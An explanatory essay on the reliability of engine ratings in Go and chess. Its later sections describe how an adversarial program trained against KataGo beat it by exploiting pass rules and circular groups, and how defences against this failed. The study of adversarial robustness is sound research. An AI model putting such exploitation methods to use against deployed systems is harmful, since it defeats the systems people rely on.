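*Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes a tournament among variants of AlphaGo and five other programs, with five seconds per move. AlphaGo on a single machine won 494 of its 495 games against the other programs, a result too one-sided to measure the gap in strength well. DeepMind therefore also gave some opponents four handicap stones and treated each handicapped program as a separate player. Crazy Stone, a leading commercial program, was rated 1929 without the stones and 2526 with them, much closer to AlphaGo's 2890.

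The ratings did not fit all of these games. A 364-point gap implies an 89% score for AlphaGo against Crazy Stone with four handicap stones, but AlphaGo won only 77% (margin of error 69% to 84%). Crazy Stone also played weaker variants of AlphaGo, and its single rating had to fit all the results.

DeepMind calculated the ratings with BayesElo and set their level by fixing the rating of Fan Hui, the European champion, at 2908, a figure from a website that rates professional players. Only ten games connected Fan Hui to the programs. In October 2015, a version of AlphaGo running on many machines played five formal games against him, winning 5–0, and five faster, informal ones, winning 3–2. The players had agreed that only the formal games would decide the match, but DeepMind used all ten for the ratings.

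A score of 8–2 corresponds to a lead of 241 points, close to the 232 between AlphaGo's 3140 and Fan Hui's 2908. But with only ten games, the true lead could plausibly be anything from zero to nearly 490 points, and the ratings of all the other programs would move with it. DeepMind also ignored differences in thinking time. AlphaGo had much longer against Fan Hui than the five seconds per move it had against other programs, so the calculation probably overrated the five-second programs relative to Fan Hui.

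AlphaGo's rating also depended heavily on its hardware. In a test with two seconds per move, it was rated 2181 with one graphics processor and 2850 with four. It reached 3168 when spread over many machines with 280 graphics processors in total.

### From 3144 to 5185

In October 2017, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues extended the scale to three newer versions of AlphaGo in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. AlphaGo Lee had beaten Lee Sedol, AlphaGo Master had beaten top professionals online, and AlphaGo Zero had learned only by playing against itself. DeepMind ran another tournament at five seconds per move, keeping the 2016 ratings fixed for three older programs and AlphaGo Fan, the version that beat Fan Hui.

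| Version | Rating | Lead over the version above | Expected score against it | Results against people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | 3144 | – | – | 8–2 against Fan Hui |
| AlphaGo Lee | 3739 | 595 | 97% | 4–1 against Lee Sedol |
| AlphaGo Master | 4858 | 1,119 | 99.8% | 60–0 online |
| AlphaGo Zero | 5185 | 327 | 87% | none published |

If we go back one version at a time, AlphaGo Zero is three links from a human result: AlphaGo Zero to AlphaGo Master, AlphaGo Master to AlphaGo Lee, and AlphaGo Lee to Lee Sedol. It is four links from Fan Hui, whose rating originally set the scale.

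DeepMind included the matches against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol when calculating AlphaGo's ratings because the ratings would otherwise have been "unrealistically high due to self-play bias", the same exaggeration seen when chess engines play themselves. But the Lee Sedol match could affect AlphaGo Lee's rating only if Lee Sedol had a rating from some other source. Silver and colleagues list fixed ratings only for the four programs, so it is unclear how much the match contributed. Five games are also weak evidence, since a 4–1 score is compatible with AlphaGo Lee being slightly weaker than Lee Sedol or more than 500 points stronger.

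The 1,446-point gap between AlphaGo Lee and AlphaGo Zero comes entirely from games between programs. Most of it is the gap between AlphaGo Lee and AlphaGo Master, which is very hard to measure. If that gap really is 1,119 points, AlphaGo Lee should win about one game in 630 against Master, and the tournament had no program rated between the two. If Master won every game, the estimated gap would depend largely on how many games they played and on BayesElo's prior assumption that players are close in strength.

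Master's 60–0 record against professionals gives only a rough lower bound on its rating. A player who wins 60 games in a row is probably at least 515 points stronger than the opposition. If those professionals had an average rating of 3600, for example, the results would fit any rating for Master above about 4100, including both the reported 4858 and a rating 700 points lower.

*Truth from Zero* (2017), a computer science blog article, measured DeepMind's achievement partly by the rating gap between AlphaGo Zero and the best human players, which was over 1,500 points. According to the rating formula, a human 1,500 points behind would win about one game in 5,600. No one has played nearly enough games to test that.

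### Zero's 89–11 win over Master

DeepMind tested the last link in the chain separately, with a 100-game match between AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master at two hours each. Zero won 89–11. The 327-point gap from the five-second tournament predicts a score of 86.8% for Zero, so the match agrees well with the ratings. The match alone gives a gap of 363 points, with a margin of error that runs from about 255 to 470.

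The agreement is useful evidence, especially as the players had far more time in the match than in the tournament. (Anyone checking the calculation should use the ordinary Elo formula. Both AlphaGo papers print a version with e in place of 10, which would give only 62% for a 200-point gap, but the papers' own examples match the ordinary formula.)

However, the match tests only the difference between Zero and Master, so no result can reveal an error lower in the chain. If the gap between Master and AlphaGo Lee should have been 600 points instead of 1,119, Master's rating would fall to 4339 and Zero's to 4666, but they would still be 327 points apart, and the formula would still predict 87 wins in 100 games.

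Master and Zero also had the same neural network architecture, search method and learning algorithm, although Master's training started from human games and it used some handwritten features. If the two programs shared a weakness that people could exploit, games between them might not expose it.

In another match, an earlier version of Zero, trained for three days, beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0 under the time controls of the Lee Sedol match. A hundred straight wins suggest a rating gap of at least 600 points, but the true gap could be far larger.

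### KataGo counts from random play

DeepMind retired AlphaGo without releasing it, so nobody else could add to the chain of games behind its rating. Other programmers built their own programs from the published methods. The best known is David Wu's open-source KataGo, which volunteers help train by running games on their computers. Some of these games pit different versions of its neural network against each other to rate those versions.

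On KataGo's scale, random play is rated zero. In a forum discussion, one network had a rating of about 13,227 after 3,292 games, with an error of 12 points. The 8,000-point gap between this rating and AlphaGo Zero's doesn't measure a difference in strength, because the two scales start at different places and no games connect them. In *KataGo Distributed Training and new networks*, Wu, who posts as lightvector, wrote that the absolute number "really, really doesn't matter". If new games between very weak early networks showed them to be 2,000 points apart instead of 2,050, every later network would lose 50 points without playing any worse.

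Wu also warned against converting large rating gaps into odds. A lead of 1,150 points means roughly that one network wins three games out of four against networks that do the same against weaker ones, and so on for six steps. It does not mean that anyone has measured odds of 750 to 1 between the top and bottom of that chain. The distance from random play to 13,227 is about 69 such steps. The small margin of error describes a network's position relative to others of similar strength. KataGo has lost games to players far below its level.

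By November 2026, KataGo's public training site had rated 958 networks from more than 2.1 million games. In August it had added networks based on transformers, the architecture behind most language models. Both networks in a game get the same number of visits, or search steps, instead of the same amount of time. A larger network takes longer per visit, so its rating can overstate how well it would do with equal time on the same computer. Wu had earlier delayed replacing a smaller type of network with a larger one because the gain in strength did not yet justify the extra computation. The site also warns that its ratings may be mildly inflated.

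### The Computer Go Server and GNU Go

The Computer Go Server (CGOS) lets anyone connect a program to play against whichever other programs are online. Games on full-sized boards have had a 15-minute time limit since 2016 (Yamashita, 2020, *CGOS max rating graph*). CGOS anchors its ratings by fixing GNU Go, an old and comparatively weak program, at 1800.

DeepMind had rated a slightly different version of GNU Go at 431, which put AlphaGo Zero 4,754 points above GNU Go on DeepMind's scale. The top program on CGOS in January 2021, a version of KataGo, was only 2,962 points above GNU Go on the CGOS scale. The two scales probably assign different numbers of points to the same difference in strength, so these figures don't show that AlphaGo Zero was about 1,800 points stronger than a leading program from more than three years later. The programs also had different hardware and time limits.

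CGOS's ratings also drifted over time. Coulom (2021), in *CGOS rating has drifted a lot*, reported that a new version of Crazy Stone was rated lower than the version from three years earlier, even though it won almost every game against that version. Coulom then connected a program with the same neural network and hardware as the old version. Yamashita (2021), *CGOS source on github*, lists the old version at 4065 and its near-copy at 3618, a gap of about 450 points between two programs of almost the same strength.

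Coulom suspected that the cause was a lack of intermediate programs. Older programs used to beat GNU Go easily and lose easily to the neural-network programs, but most of them had left the server. When neural-network programs had to earn their ratings by playing GNU Go directly, they did not climb as high. If Coulom was right, the rating gap between a strong program and a weak one depends on which programs are between them, which is also a reason to doubt the total gap measured along AlphaGo's chain.

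Coulom and Yamashita also thought that strong programs losing on time to weak ones might distort the list. Yamashita recalculated the ratings without those games, and then without games between related programs.

| Games included | Number of games | Highest rating | Rating of one version of ELF |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 731,369 | 4762 | 3686 |
| Without losses on time | 721,122 | 5245 | 4005 |
| Also without games between related programs | 592,249 | 4958 | 3855 |

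Leaving out 1.4% of the games raised the rating of ELF, another neural-network program, by 319 points. One loss to a much weaker opponent is strong evidence against a large gap, even if the stronger program lost only because it ran out of time. Removing games between related programs then lowered the ratings again, as expected if such games exaggerate differences. Neither removal solved Coulom's problem, since both resulting lists still placed an old version of Crazy Stone above a newer, stronger one.

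Wu pointed out that some programs misjudge particular openings or ladders (capturing sequences that can run across the whole board). In one complicated corner opening, a program might repeatedly choose a losing line against one opponent and avoid it against another. He suggested starting games from many positions taken from professional play, with each program playing both colours, much as chess testers do. He thought it was even more important to keep a variety of programs connected to CGOS for a long time. Coulom concluded that the Elo model was too wrong for CGOS's data and that there was no easy fix.

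### AlphaZero's match against Stockfish

In December 2017, DeepMind applied AlphaGo Zero's method to chess. The new program, AlphaZero, played 100 games against Stockfish 8, winning 28, drawing 72 and losing none. It scored 64%, which corresponds to a lead of 100 Elo points with a margin of error of about 33. The result compares AlphaZero with one version of one opponent under one set of conditions. Converting it to a rating on a list such as CCRL's would require assuming that Stockfish played as well in the match as it did on the list, and that AlphaZero would do equally well against other engines.

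Critics, including Stockfish's co-author Tord Romstad, doubted the first assumption. Stockfish had a fixed minute for every move, so it could not save time for difficult positions. It had only one gigabyte of memory for storing positions it had already examined, very little for 64 parallel search threads. It also had no opening book and was a year-old version.

The hardware was also difficult to compare. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that Stockfish examined 70 million positions per second and AlphaZero only 80,000. But AlphaZero did far more computation for each position, on specialised chips that Stockfish could not use. Neither the number of positions nor the thinking time shows whether the two sides had equal resources.

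DeepMind published a fuller account a year later, with a new match of 1,000 games. Each side had three hours plus 15 seconds per move, and Stockfish had 32 gigabytes of memory and endgame tablebases. AlphaZero won 155 games, drew 839 and lost 6. It also won matches against a newer Stockfish, against a version with an opening book, and from set opening positions. With a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time, AlphaZero still won more games than it lost.

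These results answered most of the complaints about whether AlphaZero was stronger, but they also lowered the estimate of its lead. AlphaZero's score of 57.45% in the new match gives it a lead of 52 rating points, plus or minus about 8, which is roughly half its lead in the first match. Stockfish's better settings may explain some of the drop, and longer thinking time also tends to shrink rating gaps. DeepMind never released AlphaZero, so CCRL and the other testers could not rate it against a wider range of opponents. They have instead rated Lc0, an open-source engine based on the same method.

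## Can games against people still check the scale?

People score too few points against the best engines on level terms to measure them, but a handicap can put the result back in doubt. The tester gives the human extra material or time and adjusts it until each side scores about half the points. If an engine breaks even at knight odds against players rated 2600, then

engine's rating = 2600 + value of a knight in rating points

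The value of a knight handicap is hard to determine because it depends on how strong the players are. An extra piece usually decides a game between strong players, but beginners soon lose pieces anyway. Kaufman, who had given knight odds to many students, once estimated which players would be evenly matched at that handicap.

| Player giving the knight | Evenly matched opponent | Value of the knight |
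|---|---|---|
| 1100 | 900 | 200 |
| 1400 | 1100 | 300 |
| 1800 | 1400 | 400 |
| 2400 | 1800 | 600 |

Kaufman thought the knight was worth around 1,000 points when the weaker player was an International Master, the title below grandmaster, which usually means a rating of about 2400. The player giving the knight then has to be rated about 3400, and only engines are, so the conversion depends on the engine ratings it is supposed to check.

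### From pawn odds to queen odds

The first well-known handicap matches used small advantages. In August 2014 Hikaru Nakamura, then one of the world's top ten players, played four games against Stockfish. In two he could consult an older engine, Rybka, and in the other two he had White and an extra pawn. He drew two games and lost two. In January 2016 he played four games against Komodo. He drew the two in which Komodo gave up a pawn and the one in which it gave up a rook for a knight, but lost the one he started with four free moves. Eight games are too few to estimate how much each of these kinds of help is worth.

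Komodo's successor, Komodo Dragon, won 3 games, drew 8 and lost 10 in three matches against grandmasters in which it started without a knight, according to Marcogio9 (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games*. Its score of 33% puts it about 120 rating points below its opponents at that handicap.

Since 2024, volunteers have run special versions of Lc0 (Leela Chess Zero) that play at odds on Lichess. Kaufman hosts them on his home computers, chooses their settings and reports many of their results. In the table, 3+2 means the human gets three minutes plus two seconds per move.

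| Year | Human side | Handicap | Time | Program's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Aleksandr Lenderman | knight | 15+10 | 15 out of 18 |
| 2025 | Nakamura | knight | 3+2 | 14 out of 16 |
| 2025 | Nakamura | rook | 3+2 | 9.5 out of 14 |
| 2025 | Jerusalem players, average 2166 | rook | 90+30 | 22 out of 31 |
| 2026 | Jeffery Xiong | queen for knight | 3+1 | 14 out of 34 |

Nakamura had planned three games against Leela at knight odds. He won the first, lost the next two, and kept playing for a second win but didn't get one. Chessdom's *Hikaru Nakamura vs Leela* quotes him as saying, "I think I'm okay and then I'm not okay at all." Other players in the world's top 50 had scored 4% in 80 games against the same version of Leela.

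Nakamura's score corresponds to a deficit of 338 points. Kaufman suggested in the forum thread *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!* (2025) that the match would be about even at ten minutes plus five seconds. Branislav Đošić doubted that roughly tripling the time could be worth 338 points. Kaufman agreed that 200 was more likely and added that Nakamura had resigned some games early because he only wanted another win. A 13–3 score would have meant a deficit of 255 points.

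In the rook-odds match described in Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (2025), Nakamura finished 130 rating points behind. The larger handicap was therefore worth about 200 points to him, less than he had expected. Having White in eight of the 14 games helped him, but the program had a faster graphics card than before. The matches are also so short that the true difference could easily be half or twice as large.

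### More time for the human

With more time, people do much better. In January 2025 Joel Benjamin, a grandmaster who is no longer an elite player, played eight knight-odds games against the program. He had an hour per game plus 30 seconds per move, while the program moved almost instantly. According to the thread *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (2025), he led 4–3 before the last game, so he could no longer lose the match.

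The Jerusalem event that November gave 17 players rook odds at a slow time control, with prize money for wins and draws. Kaufman's account, *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (Leela Chess Zero, 2025), gives Leela a performance rating of 2321. Against players in the world's top 50 in blitz, it had performed at 2909 with the same handicap. Kaufman concluded that slow play was worth about 600 points to the humans, compared with the usual estimate of 500, and that odds might widen the difference.

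The evidence for that last step is weak. In Jerusalem the program performed at 2417 against the titled players, and the published figures imply only about 2210 against the rest. If only the titled players count, the difference between blitz and slow play is about 490 points. Kaufman attributed the program's weaker results against lower-rated players to early draws by repetition, which they accept and stronger players decline. But the untitled players drew a smaller share of their games (3 of 14) than the titled players did (5 of 17). Another possible reason is that many participants were juniors, who were probably underrated.

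Kaufman now estimates that in slow games, a player rated about 2400 is evenly matched with the program at rook odds, and one rated about 2600 at knight odds. If a knight is worth 1,000 points at that level, the second estimate puts the program's rating at 3600, close to Stockfish's 3650 on CCRL's main list. This agreement is weak evidence, because a knight could just as plausibly be worth 800 or 1,200 points.

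In March 2026 Kaufman offered $300 to the first titled player to win a 30-game blitz match in which the program started without its queen and the human without a knight. Xiong, a grandmaster with a FIDE blitz rating above 2700, won the prize after a losing first day. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) converts the program's games at the slower permitted time control into four performance ratings, depending on which of the opponents' ratings are used.

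| Opponents' ratings used | Program's performance |
|---|---|
| FIDE blitz | 2582 |
| FIDE classical | 2614 |
| Lichess blitz | 2860 |
| Chess.com blitz | 3036 |

The programmer Christopher Whittington objected in the thread *Queen for Knight challenge* (2026) that blitz games prove little because people make simple blunders at that speed. Kaufman replied that a strong grandmaster with three minutes plus one second per move plays about as well as someone rated 2200 with half an hour. Titled players were also hard to persuade to play longer games for modest prizes, and cheating would be harder to detect in those games. He accepted that the program's rating would be several hundred points lower in slow games.

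### Playing from behind

Lc0's odds programs scored 83% at knight odds against Lenderman, while Komodo Dragon had scored 33% against other grandmasters, a gap of 400 rating points. In ordinary engine games, even Stockfish 18 is only 95 points ahead of Dragon on CCRL's two variant lists. The opponents differed, but most of the gap probably comes from how Lc0's volunteers prepared their programs.

An ordinary engine looks for the move that holds up best against the strongest replies. When it starts a knight down, every move loses to those replies, so its search tends to lead to a slow, orderly loss. An odds program needs moves that a person is likely to answer badly. The grandmaster Matthew Sadler writes that in odds chess, playing the best moves matters much less than keeping up the tension, and that the side giving odds often has to sacrifice even more material to create chances.

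Lc0's developers first used a setting called contempt, which makes the search treat the opponent as weaker. They then trained networks on knight-odds games between Lc0 with this setting and an engine that imitates strong human play. *Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) changed the search itself. In each position where the opponent is to move, the program examines replies as usual up to a set number of visits, then keeps each reply's share of the visits fixed. If a plausible mistake has received a fifth of the visits by then, it continues to receive about a fifth, even when deeper search shows that it loses. The program can search its own moves deeply while still allowing for human errors.

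Joshi tested both methods at queen odds against the same opponent.

| Positions searched per move | Wins with ordinary search | Wins with search-contempt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

Searching 20,000 positions instead of 800 would make the program much stronger in a normal game, but at queen odds with ordinary search, it made the program win less often. A rating list would therefore rank the two versions in the opposite order from the odds games. Joshi reports that the new search gained about 150 points against people online.

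An odds result therefore measures how well a program sets problems for people from a bad position. This skill overlaps with ordinary chess strength, and Kaufman is sure the knight-odds network would also beat any human from the normal start. But the contrast between Lenderman's match and Dragon's shows that preparation for odds can add hundreds of points, so a break-even handicap cannot determine an engine's place on an ordinary rating list.

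### Stones in Go

Go has used handicaps for centuries, and one stone traditionally makes up for one amateur rank. A stone's value in Elo points depends on how strong the players are. Under a formula the European Go Federation used for many years, a player one rank stronger should win about 62% of level games among beginners (87 Elo points) but about 81% among the strongest amateurs (248 points).

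Top professionals have played few public handicap games against strong programs. In January 2018 Fine Art, a program from the Chinese company Tencent, gave Ke Jie two stones and won in 77 moves. In December 2019 Lee Sedol ended his career with a three-game match against HanDol, a South Korean program. He won the first game with two stones, lost the second without a handicap and lost the third with two stones. In the handicap games HanDol also received 7.5 points of komi, so Lee's advantage was smaller than two stones usually give.

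One win in three games at about two stones is consistent with professionals' common view that the best programs are two or three stones stronger than they are. The result is hard to reconcile with AlphaGo Zero's rating, which DeepMind put about 1,500 points above the best humans. At 248 points per stone, that gap would be six stones. For the gap to be three stones, each would have to be worth 500 points. DeepMind also said in 2017 that AlphaGo Master was three stones stronger than AlphaGo Lee. Their ratings are 1,119 points apart, or about 370 per stone, but this comparison involved no people.

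Either a stone is worth more at the top level of play than any human results show, or DeepMind's scale exaggerates the gap in strength. The few handicap games aren't enough to settle which, and Fine Art and HanDol were different programs from AlphaGo Zero. Go programs also need to be prepared for handicap games. A program that chooses moves only by its estimated chance of winning has little basis for choosing between them when they all seem to lose. KataGo also estimates the final margin in points, so it can keep reducing a deficit until the opponent errs.

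### Two ratings for one network on Lichess

Lichess rates both people and programs, so games between them could in principle connect the two scales without handicaps. But people and bots rarely play each other there. The normal pairing system does not match people with bots, so people have to challenge a bot directly.

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), DeepMind's Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues trained a network to predict Stockfish's evaluations and let it choose moves without searching ahead. It reached a Lichess blitz rating of 2895 when it played only people, but 2299 when it played only bots. On a single scale, a 596-point gap would predict that the higher-rated player scores 97% against the lower-rated one, but here both ratings belong to the same network.

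Ruoss and colleagues offered three explanations for the 596-point difference. First, people resign lost games while bots play on, and the network sometimes failed to finish off a won position because it switched between several winning plans. The researchers had already reduced this problem by letting Stockfish choose among the network's best moves in completely won positions. Second, equally strong players may get different ratings in the two pools. Third, a chess master who looked at the games noticed occasional tactical mistakes, which bots may punish more reliably than people do. The researchers did not test how much each explanation contributed, so the difference cannot be used to correct other programs' ratings.

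Engine authors had noticed the problem earlier. In the thread *Lichess Blitz rating to FIDE rating* (2021), Amanj Sherwany reported that the engine Zahak was rated 3270 on CCRL's list but only about 2400 on Lichess, although it ran on four processor cores on Lichess and one for CCRL. Zahak played mostly bots, including many copies of Stockfish, and people usually chose unrated games against it. Another contributor called a different engine's Lichess rating a product of the opponents it faced. That engine had won 1,839 blitz games, drawn 11 and lost 11, a score of 99.1%. Its rating therefore depended on the formula's predictions for gaps of about 800 points, where people's results are least reliable.

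### A line between two scales

The Computer Chess Index has tried to connect its engine ratings to Lichess by running bots there. In May 2026 it published a straight line fitted to their results:

Lichess rating ≈ CCI rating / 1.8225 + 987

A gap of 100 points on the index becomes about 55 points on Lichess. Kaufman observed that people's blitz ratings on Lichess are spread more widely than their FIDE ratings, in a ratio of about six to five. Applying both conversions would turn 100 engine points into 46 FIDE points, much less than the 70 that Kaufman proposed for fast engine games. But this holds only if a Lichess point means the same for bots and people, and the network with two ratings is a reason to doubt that it does.

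The line also misses some of the bots it was based on. These are examples from the blitz ratings.

| Bot's engine | CCI rating | Lichess rating from the line | Actual Lichess rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random moves | 0 | 987 | 446 |
| Zeppelin 1.4.0 | 2217 | 2203 | 1961 |
| Sykora 0.2.1 | 2484 | 2350 | 2521 |
| Stockfish 18, strongest setting listed | 3582 | 2952 | 2981 |

The line puts Sykora 147 points above Zeppelin, but their actual Lichess ratings are 560 points apart. Six of the 13 bots are versions of Stockfish or Reckless at different strengths, so the fit depends heavily on two engines. The index's author warns that controlled engine matches and online games are not directly comparable, and sees several reasons for caution. For now, the index does not use the formula to adjust its ratings.

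### Weakened engines as yardsticks

Researchers who want a quick rating for a new chess program often play it against Stockfish at reduced strength. In *Mixture of Masters*, Frisoni, Molfetta and colleagues (2026) did this with language models trained on grandmasters' games. They played each model 100 times against each of Stockfish's six lowest skill levels, then calculated its rating from the results and the levels' Elo ratings, which the paper calls "officially calibrated".

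Stockfish's developers calibrated its levels using games between engines, anchored to one of CCRL's fast lists. The language model's seemingly human rating therefore depends on the ratings of weakened Stockfish, which depend on those of CCRL's engines, and ultimately on SSDF's old games against Swedish players. CCRL's recalculation in January 2024 lowered the ratings of many weaker engines, so the same Stockfish level could have a substantially different rating before and after that date.

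Playing conditions also affect the rating. Stockfish's documentation describes a calibration with two minutes plus one second per move, whereas Frisoni and colleagues limited the engine to 100,000 positions per move without a clock. At low levels, Stockfish weakens its play by adding random errors to its evaluations of the best moves. Human beginners make different mistakes, so a language model that scores 50% against a level rated 1500 may not score 50% against a person rated 1500. The published margin of error does not cover this bias. The tests can still show which of two models does better against weakened Stockfish.

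Programs that imitate people might be better for checking the rating scale. *Spending 10 months building the most human-like chess bot* (Buffett, 2026) compared three of them on Lichess games from September 2026, later than any of their training data. Buffett's own Chessbook-1 scored 81 out of 100 for matching human playing strength, while Maia-3 scored 56 and Allie 2.0 scored 48. Maia-3 played too strongly at low ratings, and Allie's strength drifted at both ends of the scale. Buffett designed both the test and Chessbook-1, and even a perfect imitator could be only as strong as the strongest people whose games it learned from.

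## Can a player with a far lower rating beat the top engine?

Rating each player with a single number assumes that players can be ranked in order and that the gaps between them add up. The gaps between engines often don't add up. For example, long chains of self-play matches can exaggerate a program's lead. It is worse when the players can't be ranked in order, because the ratings may then predict the wrong winner.

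Suppose A scores 90% against B, B scores 90% against C, and C scores 90% against A. If every pair plays equally often, each player scores 50% overall, so all three get the same rating. The formula then predicts a 50% score in each matchup, even though one player actually scores 90%.

Adding a copy of C to the pool also changes the ratings. B now has two opponents that it beats heavily, while A has two that beat it. The plain Elo calculation puts B 144 points above A and predicts that B will score 70% against A, although B scores 10%. *Game Theoretic Rating in N-player general-sum games with Equilibria*, a 2022 paper on rating methods, points out that averaging a player's results over a pool amounts to assuming that the player is equally likely to face each opponent in it.

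### An opponent trained to beat KataGo

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, found a cycle of this kind involving KataGo. They trained a program, called an adversary, purely to beat one KataGo network. The adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo instead of itself, and learned only from its own moves in those games. It searched ahead using KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers could run any position through that network, but the attack did not use its weights.

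The adversary began with random play and would have lost every game to a full-strength KataGo, so the researchers started it against an early KataGo network. They moved it to a stronger network whenever its win rate passed a threshold, and later they also let KataGo search more.

The first adversary exploited the way Go games end. A game ends when both players pass, and under the mechanical rules used for programs, an area bordered by both sides' stones counts for neither player. KataGo would dominate most of the board and pass while a few stray enemy stones remained there. The adversary then passed too and won with one small corner. Two human players would have agreed that the stray stones were dead. This adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo without search. Even a program that played random moves around the edge won 45% of its games as White, although KataGo's rating scale puts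 random play thousands of points below KataGo.

The researchers then programmed KataGo not to pass too early, which stopped the attack. They trained a second adversary against the repaired version, and this adversary won in a different way. It also beat the original KataGo.

| KataGo's search per move | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | 1,000 | 97.3% |
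| 1 million visits | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 50 | 72% |

With 10 million visits, KataGo takes more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer. Training the adversary took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo.

A score of 97.3% corresponds to a lead of 623 rating points, but the adversary plays Go badly. One of the researchers, a novice, beat it as both Black and White. It also played more than 2,300 games against the public on the Go server KGS, where it ranked around 17 kyu, a novice's level. The old program GNU Go ranks several grades higher on KGS, at 10 or 11 kyu. Even so, GNU Go's CGOS rating corresponds to only one win in about 25 million games against the top version of KataGo in 2021. The versions and conditions differ, but no adjustment for them would raise the predicted score of a player weaker than GNU Go anywhere near 97.3%.

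### Circular groups

A player captures a group of connected stones by filling the last empty points next to it. The second adversary starts by placing a small group that KataGo surrounds. KataGo's surrounding stones form a ring, which the adversary then surrounds from the outside and eventually captures.

A Go expert on the team analysed a typical game. KataGo estimated its winning chances at over 90% before move 10. The adversary started the inner group at move 20 and began to encircle KataGo's ring of stones at move 74. KataGo could have saved the ring until move 189, with moves that a player with a few months' experience might have found. In such games KataGo's estimate usually stays above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until the move before it.

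David Wu, KataGo's creator, suggested that the network has learned a faulty way of judging such groups. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* explains his theory that the network's method of counting liberties works when the connections between stones branch like a tree but fails when they form a loop. Wang and colleagues compared pairs of positions in which changing one or two stones broke the ring but left every group's prospects the same. Many KataGo networks evaluated the two positions very differently. This is good evidence that the ring itself causes the error, though it doesn't show exactly what the network is computing.

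More search helps only up to a point. With 500,000 visits, KataGo found a winning move in eight of ten positions where it had made its losing move after 1,600 visits. But adversaries trained against deeper search set traps that take longer to complete. In five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits per move, it still chose a losing move after a billion visits.

### Kellin Pelrine's wins by hand

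Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, learned the method from the adversary's game records and used it without a computer's help in 2023. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against the strongest bot then on KGS, a version of KataGo that someone outside the team had set up, and also beat it after giving it three, five and nine handicap stones. Pelrine also beat KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, when each had 100,000 visits per move.

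If handicap stones measured strength reliably, the last of those handicap games would make Pelrine nine stones stronger than a program of a kind that professionals consider two or three stones stronger than themselves. Handicap matches therefore have the same problem as ratings, because their results depend on how the weaker side plays.

Other Go programs have the same weakness. The adversary had trained only against KataGo, but it won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo. Other people have since used the method to beat several programs, including Fine Art.

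### Attempts to repair the weakness

In December 2022 KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with rings, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023 the original adversary won none of 50 games against a KataGo limited to 32 visits per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the improved networks, and it won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 visits.

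In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences by training new adversaries against each. All the results below are for programs that used 65,536 search visits per move.

| Defence | New adversary's wins |
|---|---|
| KataGo's own training on ring positions, up to May 2024 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training against successive adversaries | 42% |
| A transformer network instead of a convolutional one | 78% |

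In the nine-round defence, KataGo learned to beat each adversary, and then the researchers trained the adversary to win again. KataGo could usually still beat the earlier adversaries, but new ones could defeat it. Changing the ring's size or position, or the stones inside it, was enough to make KataGo fail again, although a person would find the variants about equally easy to handle. The defence did make attacks harder. A separate adversary, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computation, won 81% of games when KataGo had 512 visits but only 4% when it had 4,096.

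The third defence tested whether the fault lay in KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board. The researchers trained a program that instead used a transformer, which can relate distant points directly. It reached roughly the level of top professionals but also misjudged rings. Even the original adversary, which had never trained against this program, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits, so convolution cannot be the whole explanation. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because a program that plays only itself may rarely meet the positions it misjudges.

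They also found a weakness unrelated to rings. One adversary got KataGo's December 2023 network to give away two stones needlessly. KataGo then needed to capture a stone in return, but the rule against repeating an earlier position made that illegal. This adversary won 91% of games when KataGo used 512 visits, but won much less often when KataGo searched more.

*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports more success with networks that alternate between convolutional and transformer layers. On 24 games from the original attack, the mixed network reduced the estimated probability of a successful attack from 70% to 24%. But both networks were small and had learned from human games, and the test used a known attack. Tseng's defences also worked against known attacks, but they failed against new ones.

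In 2026 KataGo's main training moved to transformers. KataGo's developers reported in September that training was fast and going well, but that the new networks were probably not yet as strong as they should be. The earlier transformer's losses are a reason to doubt that changing the architecture alone will remove the weakness.

### Why the rating games missed it

KataGo's training site says that its rating games involve a variety of networks "to avoid rock-paper-scissors". But these are all KataGo networks, and none plays to build rings. Two networks that misjudge rings will seldom create one, and when they do, neither has learned to exploit it. Millions of such games can therefore rank the networks precisely without revealing the fault. As far as Wang and colleagues knew, none of the professionals and enthusiasts who had used KataGo since 2019 had exploited the fault either.

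Adding the adversary to the pool would not necessarily have helped. If it had played only the network it was trained to beat, the calculation would have rated it 623 points above that network and left KataGo's rating unchanged. A novice-level program might then have topped the list as the strongest Go player in the world. Only games against weak opponents would have exposed the contradiction, and testers would have noticed it only by comparing predicted and actual scores for each pair of players.

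### When is one number enough?

Balduzzi and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, proposed a multidimensional Elo rating that can represent cycles. In its simplest form, each player has a rating R and two further numbers, x and y. The rating difference in the usual formula becomes

D = R_A − R_B + (x_A × y_B − y_A × x_B)

The three players who each beat the next in 90% of games can have equal ratings. If A has the extra numbers (21, 0), B has (−10.5, 18.2) and C has (−10.5, −18.2), the expression in brackets comes to 382 for A against B, B against C and C against A. The Elo formula turns 382 points into 90%, so all three predictions are now right. But the extra numbers have to be estimated from games, so they could not have revealed KataGo's weakness before an opponent built rings. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) adds that copies of a player can distort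 these ratings too.

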